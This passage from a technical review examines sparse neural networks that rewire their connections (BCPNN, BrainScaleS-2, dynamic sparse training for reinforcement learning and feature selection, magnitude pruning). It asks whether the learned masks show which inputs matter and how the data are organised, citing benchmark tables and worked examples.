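where $p_{imjk}$ is the average for the two together and $p_{im}$ and $p_{jk}$ are the averages for each alone. If a pixel and a hidden unit are each on for half of the images and both on for 40% of them, the weight is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. If both are on for only 10%, it is −0.92, and if they are independent it is zero.

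An appendix to the 2024 paper proves that, for a single group, these updates are steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a mixture model. The group sorts images into 100 types according to the pixels it receives. The proof assumes the group's connections are fixed. The rule for changing them is a separate, greedy procedure without such a guarantee.

### The score and the swap

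Where the mask has a zero, the BCPNN has a "silent" connection. It passes no signal to the hidden group, but the network keeps updating the connection's running averages. The BCPNN can therefore compare absent connections by their weights, which SET, DEEP R and RigL cannot do. This uses more memory. With 400 hidden groups, the network stores about 63 million joint averages for the 6 million weights in use at any time.

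Every 500 training images, the algorithm scores each connection, active or silent, by

$$U_{ij} = \frac{I_{ij}}{F_i}, \qquad I_{ij} = \sum_{m,k} p_{imjk} \log \frac{p_{imjk}}{p_{im}\,p_{jk}}$$

$I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between pixel $i$ and group $j$, which measures how much knowing the pixel's state reduces uncertainty, on average, about which unit of the group is active. It is zero for a pixel that is always black. $F_i$ is the number of groups to which pixel $i$ has an active connection. The 2020 version divided by $1 + F_i$, so the score is defined even for a pixel that has lost all its active connections.

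For each hidden group, the algorithm then finds the active connection with the lowest score and the silent one with the highest. If the silent connection's score is more than 1.1 times the active one's, the two swap places. On MNIST, the algorithm tries this up to 100 times per group in each round. Every group keeps exactly 78 active connections, about 10% of the pixels, but the number of groups that each pixel feeds can change freely.

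The division by $F_i$ spreads the groups over the image. Suppose each pixel has the same mutual information with every group (again an illustration, not a published result). Without the division, all the groups would rank the pixels identically and connect to the same 78. With it, a pixel's score falls each time another group connects to it. If pixel A has a mutual information of 0.06 and feeds 60 groups, its score is 0.001. If pixel B has 0.03 and feeds 10 groups, its score is 0.003, so a group connected to A but not to B swaps A for B. After 12 such swaps, A feeds 48 groups and B feeds 22, and their scores are within 10% of each other. In general, swapping stops when the number of groups a pixel feeds is roughly proportional to its mutual information.

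The division does not explain why any one group's pixels should lie side by side. The rule does not use distance, so the patches have to come from the mutual information, which in a real network differs from group to group. They probably grow from small chance imbalances. A group begins with 78 pixels scattered at random, and its units start to stand for different patterns over those pixels. If a few more of the pixels happen to lie in one corner, the patterns will reflect what goes on there. Silent connections from nearby pixels will then score well, because neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be on or off together. Swaps bring those pixels in, the units come to depend more on the corner, and distant pixels score worse. Ravichandran and colleagues also attribute the patches to the high correlations between nearby pixels.

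### What the BCPNN learned on images

Ravichandran and colleagues followed the fields of seven randomly chosen groups during training on MNIST. The 78 pixels in each field were scattered at first but gathered into compact patches, which stopped moving noticeably after about 5,000 images. The average number of swaps fell and the scores levelled off. The network rewired once every 500 images, so this took about ten rounds, or a twelfth of one pass through the training set. Training lasted five passes, so the weights had much longer to adjust. The patches must reflect a regularity strong enough to show up in a few thousand digits.

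The size of the patches reflects the fan-in the designers chose, not the data. With 78 inputs per unit, any compact patch in this network has to be about ten pixels across. Ravichandran and colleagues tried fan-ins from 1% to 50% of the inputs and found that accuracy was usually best between 50 and 200 inputs. Some fan-ins therefore suit the data better than others, but the rewiring rule does not help find them.

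The weights a network develops also depend on its learning rule. The 2020 paper trained three dense networks on the same digits. An autoencoder and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which both learn by reconstructing their input, also developed localised weights without rewiring. A Hebbian network designed by Krotov and Hopfield developed weights that resembled whole digits.

To test whether the learned connections help, Ravichandran and colleagues trained the 2024 network without labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on the activity of its hidden units. They compared the learned mask with a random mask that had the same fan-in of 78, and with a preset mask that connects each group to a square of 9 by 9 pixels, a fan-in of 81. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothing in the same format), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The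 figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Data and input encoding | Random | Preset 9 × 9 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| SVHN, grey-scale edge filters | 76.5 | 79.2 | 83.9 |
| SVHN, colour edge filters | 81.0 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| SVHN, clustered values | 76.9 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, grey-scale edge filters | 46.3 | 51.8 | 53.7 |
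| CIFAR-10, colour edge filters | 53.3 | 55.2 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10, clustered values | 53.8 | 56.0 | 60.2 |

Learned connections beat random ones in every row, by 2.3 to 7.9 points. They also beat the preset squares, though by only 0.1 points on MNIST. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that the advantage over the squares may come from placing more fields in the centre of the image, where the object usually is. If so, a designer could have achieved part of the benefit of rewiring by placing more fields there by hand.

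Some rows show more than others about learning without a map of the image. The network needs its inputs as small groups of units, so Ravichandran and colleagues had to convert the colour images first. The edge filters compare small windows of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels, which adds information about the image's layout before learning starts. The clustering method converts each input value separately and uses no layout. The gains over random wiring in the clustered rows (5.3 and 6.4 points) and on the two grey-scale data sets are therefore the cleaner evidence.

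MNIST is again the weakest test. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches 91.3%, and random wiring raises that to 96.3%. Fixed edge-like filters with local windows match the learned network there. The paper reports their accuracy as 98.9% in one table and 98.4% in another. CIFAR-10 separates the masks better, but the best result on it is 61.2%, compared with 99.5% for a large modern network that the paper cites. The BCPNN has a single hidden layer, and Ravichandran and colleagues name deeper versions as the next step.

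### Molecules and malware

Three other data sets contain no images, so the 9 by 9 squares have no equivalent. Two of them, HIV and MUV, describe each molecule by 1,024 features. The model must predict chemical or biological activity, in one task for HIV and twelve for MUV. The third, EMBER, describes Windows programs by 2,381 attributes, and the task is to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. For the molecules, Ravichandran and colleagues report the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

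| Data | Measure | Random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | ranking score | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.09 |
| MUV | ranking score | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| EMBER | accuracy, % | 93.4 ± 0.29 | 93.5 ± 0.34 |

The gains are small next to the variation between runs. On EMBER the hidden layer is useful, since a linear classifier on the inputs reaches only 89.4%, but random connections account for nearly all of that improvement. The paper reports that learned wiring beats random wiring with $p < 0.001$ over all eleven comparisons, the eight on images and these three. With eleven pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test it uses cannot give a two-sided value below 0.00098, and it gives that value whenever all the differences have the same sign. The result therefore shows that learned wiring came out ahead in all eleven comparisons, six of which come from two image collections encoded in three ways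 each. It gives little information about the size of the advantage on any one data set.

The rewiring rule runs on these data unchanged because it does not use image layout. Its benefit seems to depend on the inputs forming strongly related groups, as pixels do. The 1,024 molecular features also cannot be arranged into a meaningful image, so the learned connections would be hard to inspect even if they mattered more.

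### Rewiring on the BrainScaleS-2 chip

Local rules suit chips that imitate nerve cells with electronic circuits, because each connection is a physical component and each neuron has a fixed number of them. Billaudelle, Cramer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system*, implemented rewiring on a prototype of one such chip, BrainScaleS-2, with 32 spiking neurons and 32 connection circuits per neuron. Each circuit stores a weight and the address of one input, and ignores pulses from all other addresses. The chip's processor rewires a connection by overwriting the address.

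The weight of the connection from input $j$ to neuron $i$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha f_{ij} - \beta\, v_i\, w_{ij} + \gamma\, \eta_{ij}$$

The quantity $f_{ij}$ is large when the input tends to fire just before the neuron, and has an upper limit. The second term pulls the weight towards zero, faster for large weights and for neurons with a high firing rate $v_i$. The third is random noise, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Without the noise, the weight settles at $\alpha f_{ij} / (\beta v_i)$. Every fifth pass through the data, the chip checks which weights have fallen below a threshold $\theta_w$, and gives each of those connections a new random input and a small starting weight. An input therefore keeps its connection if $f_{ij}$ is above $\beta v_i \theta_w / \alpha$. Unlike SET, this method has no quota of connections to drop, so rewiring slows by itself as the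 neurons find inputs whose weights stay above the threshold.

Billaudelle and colleagues tested their network on the Iris data set, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They used two of the measurements, petal length and width, as coordinates on a plane and scattered artificial receptors over it at random. Each receptor fires most when a flower's measurements fall exactly on it, and less the farther away they are. Three output neurons stood for the three species, and during training an extra "teacher" input made the correct one fire. So the learning rule was local but, unlike the BCPNN, it used labels.

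The receptors were grouped into bundles, and each output neuron had one connection per bundle, which could switch between the receptors in it. Bundles of one therefore allowed no rewiring. When the bundles grew and the number of connections stayed the same, accuracy on flowers held back from training rose, reaching 92.3% with eight receptors per bundle. When the bundles grew from two to eight and the number of receptors stayed the same, the number of connections fell to a quarter, but accuracy stayed at about 92%. With rewiring, six connections per neuron did as well as more than 32 without it. Each test used only 30 flowers, so one flower changes a test's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, though the results are averaged over 20 random starts. Billaudelle and colleagues also made each receptor respond to a smaller area as the number of receptors grew, so some of the improvement over bundles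 of one may come from a finer description of the flowers.

To judge the learned choices, they built a comparison network by hand, using full knowledge of the data. For each species and each bundle, they connected the receptor that fired most on average over all the training flowers of that species. Learning had largely favoured the same receptors, although it picked the very best ones slightly less often, and the two networks were about equally accurate. The comparison network was slightly more accurate when its weights were proportional to the receptors' average firing than when they were all equal, so accuracy on this task depended mostly on the choice of connections and only a little on the weights. The learned fields, averaged over 100 runs, form three clusters on the plane that closely match where the flowers of each species lie. A table of average activities for each species would have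 given nearly the same map.

In single runs, about five of each neuron's six connections became stable, while the sixth kept moving from receptor to receptor. On average, then, one of a neuron's connections at the end of training is uninformative about the data. The steady decay of weights also lets the network drop connections that no longer work. When Billaudelle and colleagues moved all the receptors to new random places after 200 passes, accuracy fell to about chance. Old weights then sank below the threshold, rewiring sped up, and accuracy recovered. The rewiring took about 3% of the time the chip spent updating connections.

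### Connections grown from active pixels

New connections can also start from inputs that are active at the time. A programmer working alone posted an example, a "self-organised neural network", on the forum LessWrong. It has a group of neurons for each digit and begins with no connections. Before it learns from an image, the program creates a few connections from lit pixels to random neurons that have fewer than ten. Weights change in fixed steps and decay over time, and the program cuts any connection whose weight gets too small. The author claims 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with shuffled pixels, using 750,000 connections, and a reader who ran a smaller version measured about 98.5%. Another reader found that the program did poorly on Fashion-MNIST. The author reported about 90% after adjusting two settings, but wrote that the program gives bad results on CIFAR as it stands. None of this has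 been peer reviewed, and the author says the accuracy depends above all on a rule that selects which images to learn from, so the project is weak evidence for the value of rewiring. He also says that very different sets of connections reach the same accuracy, which, if true, is a reason for caution in interpreting the connections from a single run.

### Rules that use distance

In some models of the cortex, the positions of neurons influence how connections grow. In Bertens and Lee's *Emergence of Hierarchical Layers in a Single Sheet of Self-Organizing Spiking Neurons*, neurons that have recently fired grow connections to one another, and the weights of long connections change more slowly, which makes those connections more likely to disappear. Each neuron keeps at most its 64 strongest incoming and 64 strongest outgoing connections. The limit on outgoing connections has the same effect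 as the division in the BCPNN score: when too many neurons connect to one input, those with the weakest connections lose them and have to find other inputs.

Teichmann and Hamker (2016), in *Spatial Synaptic Growth and Removal for Learning Individual Receptive Field Structures*, modelled V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, and trained the model on natural scenes with Hebbian rules. A new connection is more likely to form where the neighbouring connections are strong, and a weak connection is more likely to vanish than a strong one. This growth rule favours compact receptive fields from the start, so their compactness is not a finding about the data. Their size could be one, because no fixed fan-in determines it and fields can grow beyond their initial boundaries or shrink within them.

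Teichmann and Hamker tested this by starting the model with connection areas of half, three-quarters and five-quarters of the original size in one dimension. The learned fields ended up at similar sizes in all versions, though the abstract gives no measurements of how similar they were. The result shows that the starting connections did not determine the size, so the images or the growth and removal rules may have. Separating these two would require keeping the rules and changing the images.

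## The case that wiring shows which inputs matter

A network that has few connections and can move them should end up with most of them on the inputs that help it. Counting each input's connections would then rank the inputs by how informative they are. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a sparse layer improves faster by moving its connections than a dense layer does by adjusting its weights. A dense layer starts with a weight on every useless input and has to shrink each one, while a sparse layer can drop its connections to useless inputs and place them elsewhere.

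As described earlier, connections to useful inputs grow stronger, so they survive more rounds of dropping. But ranking inputs by their number of connections works only if that number closely follows their usefulness. The best way to check this is to use data where the experimenter knows which inputs are useless.

### Counting, strength and attribution

Counting treats all connections alike, although some have much larger weights than others. Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, proposed neuron strength instead, the sum of the absolute weights leaving an input. For input $j$,

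$$s_j = \sum_i |W_{ij}|$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons of the first hidden layer and an absent connection adds zero. They also tried ranking inputs by the number of connections, alone and combined with strength, and found that strength gave better accuracy and more stable results. The inputs need similar ranges for this to be fair. A length recorded in centimetres has values 100 times larger than the same length in metres, so it needs weights 100 times smaller to have the same effect. For this reason most of the experiments below first rescale each input to mean zero and variance one.

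Strength ignores everything after the first layer. In their 2024 comparison of SET and RigL, Atashgahi and colleagues introduced a measure that takes in the whole network. It asks how much each output changes when an input changes slightly:

$$S_j = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left| \frac{\partial f_c(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

Here $f_c$ is the output for class $c$, and the inner sum runs over $m$ examples. They call this neuron attribution and add it up over all training steps.

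The three measures can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose there are three inputs, two hidden neurons with rectifiers and one output:

$$h_1 = \sigma(0.9x_1 + 0.2x_3), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(0.6x_2 - 0.3x_3), \qquad f = 0.5h_1 + 2h_2$$

For the example (1, 1, 0), both neurons are on, and the slopes of $f$ are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for $x_1$, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for $x_2$ and 0.5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.5 for $x_3$. For (1, 0, 1), the total of $h_2$ is −0.3, so that neuron is off and the slopes are 0.45, 0 and 0.1. Averaging the absolute values over the two examples gives the last row of the table.

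| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron strength | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each measure ranks a different input highest. The connection count depends only on the mask. Connection strength also depends on the first layer's weights, and attribution depends on the later weights and the examples as well. Evidence that attribution finds useful inputs is therefore not necessarily evidence that the mask identifies them.

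### Robots with mostly useless inputs

Grooten and colleagues tested this view on four simulated robots from a standard set of control tasks. They added inputs that contain only random numbers, so they knew those inputs were irrelevant. The robot HalfCheetah has 17 inputs of its own. It has 170 in total when 90% are noise, and 1,700 when 99% are. The agents, the programs that control the robots, are not told which inputs are real. They learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and their total reward over a test run is called the return.

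The dense agents used two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method under test, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), uses the same algorithms and layer sizes but makes the input layer 80% sparse. Every 1,000 steps, it drops the 5% of that layer's connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number at random, with starting weights of zero. This is SET applied to one layer. Training lasted a million steps, and each setting had five random starts.

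Each input, real or noise, began with about 256 × 0.2 = 51 connections. For HalfCheetah with 90% noise, the average number of connections then rose steadily for the real inputs and fell for the noise inputs, with both TD3 and SAC.

The network cannot filter out the noise inputs completely. The input layer has about 8,700 connections, and the 17 real inputs can use only 4,352 of them, or half, even if each connects to all 256 neurons. The other half must go to the 153 noise inputs, about 28 each. On average, then, a real input can have at most nine times as many connections as a noise input, and a picture of this layer will always show thousands of connections to inputs that are useless by construction. The number of connections on an input therefore means little unless it is compared with the numbers on other inputs.

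In a separate test, Grooten and colleagues set the layer's sparsity equal to the noise level, which leaves just enough connections for the real inputs. The returns were similar to those with 80% sparsity. They were lower at noise levels of 90% and 99%, and higher at 95% and 98%.

The next table gives the returns with TD3 when 90% of the inputs were noise.

| Robot | Real inputs | All inputs | Return, dense | Return, ANF |
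|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 376 | 3,760 | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 170 | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 170 | 3,555 | 4,622 |
| Hopper | 11 | 110 | 2,942 | 3,330 |

On Humanoid, the dense agent hardly learned the task, while ANF did about as well as dense agents do without noise. ANF kept up this level on the other three robots until 98% of the inputs were noise, but on Humanoid it too struggled at the higher noise levels. Humanoid has many more inputs of its own, so the same percentage means far more noise inputs. HalfCheetah with 99% noise has 1,700 inputs, fewer than half as many as Humanoid with 90%. At 98%, Humanoid has 18,800 inputs, and each hidden neuron starts with about 3,760 connections, of which only 75 go to real inputs. The number of noise inputs per neuron may matter more than their share.

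A higher return alone does not show that the connections moved to the right inputs. On Humanoid at 90% noise, an agent with a fixed random mask on its input layer also beat the dense agent, though it did much worse than ANF. Grooten and colleagues suggest that having fewer connections to noise already reduces the distraction. Only the gap between the fixed mask and ANF reflects rewiring.

The reshuffled-input test is stronger evidence. With 95% noise, the experimenters trained agents for four million steps and randomly rearranged all the inputs after every million, without telling the agent. After each shuffle, the average number of connections to real inputs dropped almost to its starting value, because most real signals now arrived where there had been noise, but it recovered quickly. In the actor, the network that chooses the robot's movements, the old positions lost connections and the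 new ones gained them. Returns fell after each shuffle, and ANF recovered faster than the dense agents on all four robots, although some Humanoid agents had trouble after the third shuffle. Since the connections followed the signals to new positions, neither the position of an input nor a lucky start can explain where they gathered.

### When the noise is harder to filter out

The noise in these tests had an average of zero, which makes it easier to ignore. On HalfCheetah with 98% noise, ANF with SAC reached a return of 9,250, compared with 6,124 for the dense agent. When the noise had an average of 1, the returns were 5,642 and 3,744. With an average of 4, they fell to 637 for ANF and −35 for the dense agent.

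To explain why connections to noise should still weaken, Grooten and colleagues use a small model. The right answer is $a x_1$, the network computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and $x_2$ is noise. For half the squared error, the gradient on the noise weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \big((w_1 - a)\,x_1 + w_2 x_2\big)\,x_2$$

Once $w_1$ is close to $a$, only $w_2 x_2^2$ remains, and this pushes $w_2$ towards zero whatever the average of $x_2$. But this argument holds only near the end of learning, because earlier the term $(w_1 - a)\,x_1 x_2$ also matters. Since the two inputs are independent, its average is $(w_1 - a)$ times the average of $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$. If the noise averages zero, so does this term. If neither average is zero, the term steadily pushes the noise weight until $w_1$ reaches $a$. For a while the noise input serves as a constant that makes up for the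 network's other errors, so a rule that keeps large weights tends to keep its connections. This may partly explain the collapse at an average of 4.

In another test, the noise followed the same distributions of values as the real inputs. Returns on HalfCheetah with 90% noise were considerably lower for both agents, but ANF stayed well ahead. ANF therefore does not need the real inputs and the noise to have different distributions of values. Unlike the noise, however, the real inputs vary together because they describe parts of one body.

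The added inputs in these experiments are known to be useless, but not all of the robot's own inputs are known to be useful. On Humanoid, a simulator fault made some of them always zero. On HalfCheetah, some of the 17 real inputs ended with fewer than the 51 connections they had started with. Grooten and colleagues take this to mean that the task does not need those inputs. The method could also have missed something useful, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

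### QuickSelection and WAST

A network can also rank inputs without labels or rewards. QuickSelection, which Atashgahi and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, here from a copy with random noise added. SET rewires the network after every epoch, and after training, QuickSelection keeps the inputs with the greatest strength. On MNIST, the central pixels were the strongest after ten epochs. They also had the most connections in the SET network of Mocanu and colleagues, but this pattern may show only which pixels vary.

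Madelon is a better test because its makers chose which inputs would be useful. Of its 500 inputs, five are informative, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Atashgahi and colleagues ranked the inputs with QuickSelection and removed them one at a time, training a new classifier at each step. When they removed the lowest-ranked inputs first, accuracy rose and peaked after 480 removals. When they removed the highest-ranked first, accuracy fell sharply and reached chance after 20 removals. So the ranking put the useful inputs at the top, although the network that produced it was trained without labels.

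This success probably depends partly on how Madelon is built. Five numbers determine all 20 useful inputs, so an autoencoder can use each useful input to help reproduce the others, while a noise input helps only with itself. Useful inputs therefore get large weights because they are related to one another. The training doesn't use the labels, so in data where the related inputs aren't the ones that predict the label, an autoencoder could rank the wrong inputs first.

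QuickSelection adds connections at random and needs many epochs to find the useful inputs. Sokar, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?*, speed this up with a method called WAST, which steers new connections towards inputs that already look important. The importance of input $i$ is a running total:

$$I_i^{(t)} = I_i^{(t-1)} + \lambda\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\right| + (1-\lambda)\sum_j |W_{ij}|$$

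Here $j$ runs over the hidden neurons, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the network's reconstruction of the input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term grows with the reconstruction error, and the second is neuron strength. WAST adds connections to the inputs with the highest totals and drops the connections with the smallest product of weight and input total.

On MNIST, WAST's connections had already gathered on the central pixels after one epoch, while QuickSelection's were still spread almost evenly. Part of this difference arises because WAST rewires after every batch of 128 images, about 470 times per epoch, while QuickSelection rewires once per epoch. When Sokar and colleagues rewired QuickSelection after every batch, it also found the central pixels sooner. On Madelon after ten epochs, a classifier using the 20 inputs that WAST chose was 83.3% accurate, while one using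 QuickSelection's 20 was 52.7% accurate, little better than guessing. After 100 epochs, QuickSelection had caught up, with 82.1%.

Sokar and colleagues also removed parts of the importance formula one at a time. The figures are percentage accuracies with 20 chosen inputs for Madelon and 50 for USPS (handwritten digits), HAR (phone-sensor recordings of people's movements), PCMAC (text) and SMK (gene measurements from smokers with and without lung cancer).

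| Version of WAST | Madelon | USPS | HAR | PCMAC | SMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.3 | 96.7 | 91.2 | 60.5 | 84.7 |
| Without the error term | 55.5 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| Without the strength term | 82.5 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 58.7 | 75.3 |
| Without the running total | 81.6 | 96.6 | 90.7 | 58.3 | 78.9 |

Removing the error term lowered WAST's accuracy on Madelon by 28 points. Without that term, WAST gives new connections to inputs that already have large weights, so a noise input that happens to start with large weights can attract more connections, which strengthen it further. Connections that gather on an input are evidence about the data only if something other than the existing connections decides where they go. In SET that is the random growth, and in the complete WAST it is the error. The strength term helped most on SMK, but the test set there has only 38 people,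 so one person changes the accuracy by 2.6 points. On HAR, WAST did slightly better without the strength term.

In PCMAC, a set of documents in two classes, the inputs that matter for reproducing the texts are mostly not the ones that matter for classifying them. The 50 inputs that WAST chose gave only 60.5% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. LassoNet, which trains a dense network with labels and penalises it for using many inputs, reached 86.5% with 50 inputs in the same experiments.

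### Sparse and dense networks on 18 data sets

The 2024 comparison by Atashgahi and colleagues used labels throughout and included dense networks as well as SET and RigL. The score is again the accuracy of a separate classifier on the 100 highest-ranked inputs. When inputs were ranked by attribution, the SET networks did better than the dense ones on 11 of the 18 data sets. They did worse on two image sets, four of the five biological sets and Madelon.

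Most of these differences are small. The sparse network's advantage exceeded both methods' standard deviations on only one data set, PCMAC, where accuracy was 87.9% with the sparse network and 85.0% with the dense one. On MNIST the difference was 0.01 points. When inputs were ranked by neuron strength, the sparse networks did better on 12 data sets and equalled the dense ones on MNIST. The clearest gains were on the three text collections, where the inputs chosen by strength in the sparse networks gave accuracy 3.8 to 6.3 points higher.

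These figures come from rankings summed over all of training. The comparison also includes rankings from the last training step alone, which is closer to inspecting a finished network. On the text collections, using only the last step lowered the accuracy from strength rankings by 5 to 16 points in dense networks and by no more than 2 in sparse ones. This is good evidence for the view, because it means the final weights of the sparse networks kept most of the information about which inputs had been useful, while those of the dense networks lost much of it.

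A reliable ranking would be most valuable for the biological data sets, where each input is a gene or something similar and a researcher would want to know which to study. These five sets have between 96 and 187 samples and thousands of inputs. LassoNet was much more accurate than the sparse network on two of them, with 90.0% against 66.0% on Lymphoma and 90.9% against 78.3% on CLL. The sparse network used 88% fewer operations on average. Rewiring takes little computation but is often not the most accurate way to rank inputs. Over all 18 data sets, LassoNet had the best accuracy on ten and the SET network with attribution on seven.

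### What the loss on Madelon means

On Madelon, dense networks did better than sparse ones with both rankings, scoring 84.4% against 78.4% with strength and 81.5% against 76.6% with attribution. The only other data set where sparse networks lost by more than the standard deviations of both methods was CLL, and only with strength. Madelon is also the only one of the 18 data sets whose useful inputs were planted among noise, so a sparse network should have done best there if scarce connections gather on informative inputs.

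Only 20 of Madelon's inputs are useful, so at least 80 of the 100 given to the classifier were noise, whichever network chose them. A lower accuracy could mean that the sparse network missed some useful inputs, or that it found all 20 but added noise inputs that misled the classifier more. Telling these apart would require checking which of the 20 useful inputs were among the 100. The experiments with 20 chosen inputs show that sparse autoencoders can rank Madelon's useful inputs very well.

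The 2024 result still weakens one explanation for the success of sparse networks. In 2020, Atashgahi and colleagues found that dense autoencoders did badly on Madelon, and suggested that dense layers fit every input, including the noise. An autoencoder has to reproduce the noise inputs, so its training rewards keeping weights on them. Training with labels doesn't reward this, and the dense networks trained that way in 2024 ranked the inputs well. Limiting connections seems to help when the training task rewards fitting noise. Otherwise, a dense network can learn small weights for useless inputs without losing any connections.

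Sparsity may also have hurt the ranking. The sparsity for each data set was chosen to minimize the network's validation loss, which need not give the best ranking, and for Madelon it was 95%. If the remaining connections are spread evenly, each first-layer neuron starts with about 25 of the 500 inputs, of which on average just one is useful. Only about a quarter of the neurons would start with two or more useful inputs. If the label depends on several useful inputs together, most neurons start with too few of them, and the rule that drops small weights may remove a useful connection before the neuron gains the others it needs.

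### Inputs that suffice and inputs that matter

Nearly all of these scores measure how well a new classifier does with the chosen inputs. A high score shows that the inputs are enough for a good classifier, but not that they are the ones that matter, because another set might do just as well. With 50 of MNIST's 784 pixels, the classifier reached 95.3% accuracy using WAST's selection and 94.1% using QuickSelection's. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so shifting many of the chosen pixels by one place would probably reduce accuracy very little.

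Suppose that inputs A and B are exact copies that help predict the answer, and that the only other input, C, is noise. A sparse network might put all its connections on A and none on B. A classifier that uses A alone can be as accurate as any other, but this does not make B irrelevant, since a network with a different starting mask could have chosen B. Removing A and retraining would not show that A matters either, because B would take its place. Accuracy would fall only if both were removed. An input can also be useful only because it cancels noise in another input (a suppressor variable), so a large weight does not show that the input predicts the answer by itself.

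The removal test on Madelon is more informative than the accuracy tables. Removing the lowest-ranked inputs shows that the top 20 suffice, and removing the highest-ranked ones shows that the other 480 cannot replace them. Together the results identify the set of inputs that matter, but they do not rank its members, because 15 of the 20 can be calculated from the other five. The robots' real inputs that ended with few connections may also duplicate information from other inputs. If so, their low connection counts show only that the robot could manage without them.

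The best measure can also differ between the two questions. In SET networks, inputs chosen by attribution gave higher accuracy than those chosen by strength on 12 of the 18 data sets. But Atashgahi and colleagues also tested the choice of inputs directly. They generated data with 200 inputs, 100 of them informative, and counted how many of the informative inputs each method placed in its top 100. Choosing at random would find half on average. All methods found more as the number of samples grew, and with 1,000 samples or more, strength found more than attribution did in both dense and sparse networks. LassoNet found more than either with 500 or 1,000 samples and about as many as strength with 10,000.

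## The case that receptive fields show how data are organised

Neuron strength and similar measures rank inputs one at a time, while a receptive field also shows which inputs a neuron combines. Some researchers argue that when a fully connected network develops compact receptive fields that neither its design nor its training rule favoured, the shape of those fields reveals how the data are organised.

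The patches that the BCPNN formed on handwritten digits fit this view. But the best evidence comes from networks trained by gradient descent on photographs and artificial images, because in those experiments researchers changed the data and checked whether the local fields disappeared.

### Compact fields after pruning

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on ImageNet32, a set of about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network has 3,072 inputs, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. Iterative magnitude pruning removed 30% of each layer's remaining weights per round. They did not enlarge the training set with shifted copies of the images, as is common, because this could have biased the network towards features that do not depend on position.

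Accuracy rose from less than 9% to more than 12% by the time pruning had removed 99% of the weights. Both figures are low, but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Random pruning to that level would leave each first-layer neuron with about 31 connections. Magnitude pruning left most neurons with few connections and a minority with many more. Deleting the neurons with the most connections reduced accuracy much faster than deleting those with the fewest.

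Pellegrini and Biroli drew the masks of the 30 most connected neurons. Every mask was well localised. Some were single patches, some were symmetric about the vertical axis of the image, and some lay around its edges. Many were horizontal or vertical stripes, including parallel lines one or two pixels apart. In long masks the weights alternated between positive and negative across the stripe, as in the ten-pixel stroke detector described earlier. Similar masks appeared at different places in the image, much as a convolutional network applies one filter everywhere. Neurons in the middle of the ranking, with about 20 connections each, had less clear shapes, so the 30 masks show more structure than a typical neuron's mask would.

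### Measuring locality by counting pairs

Pictures chosen by eye can mislead, so Pellegrini and Biroli also measured locality over the whole layer. They took every pair of pixels that connect to the same neuron and noted the displacement $\mathbf d$ between them, in columns and rows. The measure $S(\mathbf d)$ is the number of pairs with each displacement:

$$S(\mathbf d) = \sum_j \;\sum_{i,i'\,:\;\mathbf d_{ii'}=\mathbf d} m_{ij}\,m_{i'j}$$

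Here $m_{ij}$ is the mask's entry for pixel $i$ and neuron $j$. For example, three neurons on a grid of 5 by 5 pixels might each have four connections. Each neuron's four pixels form six pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, giving twelve per neuron.

| Mask | Counts at each displacement (columns, rows) |
|---|---|
| Block of 2 by 2 | 2 each at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1); 1 each at (±1, ±1) |
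| Vertical line of four | 3 each at (0, ±1); 2 each at (0, ±2); 1 each at (0, ±3) |
| Four corners of the grid | 2 each at (±4, 0) and (0, ±4); 1 each at (±4, ±4) |

If we plot the counts as a map with zero displacement in the middle, the block gives a small spot at the centre, the line gives a vertical streak, and the corners leave the centre empty.

A mask can look local on this map simply because an image contains more pairs of near pixels than of distant ones. On a 32 by 32 grid, a neuron that connects to every pixel has $(32-|d_x|)(32-|d_y|)$ pairs at displacement $(d_x, d_y)$, which gives 992 pairs one column apart, 512 pairs 16 columns apart and a single pair for opposite corners. Pellegrini and Biroli checked this baseline and found that the counts for localised neurons fell clearly faster with distance.

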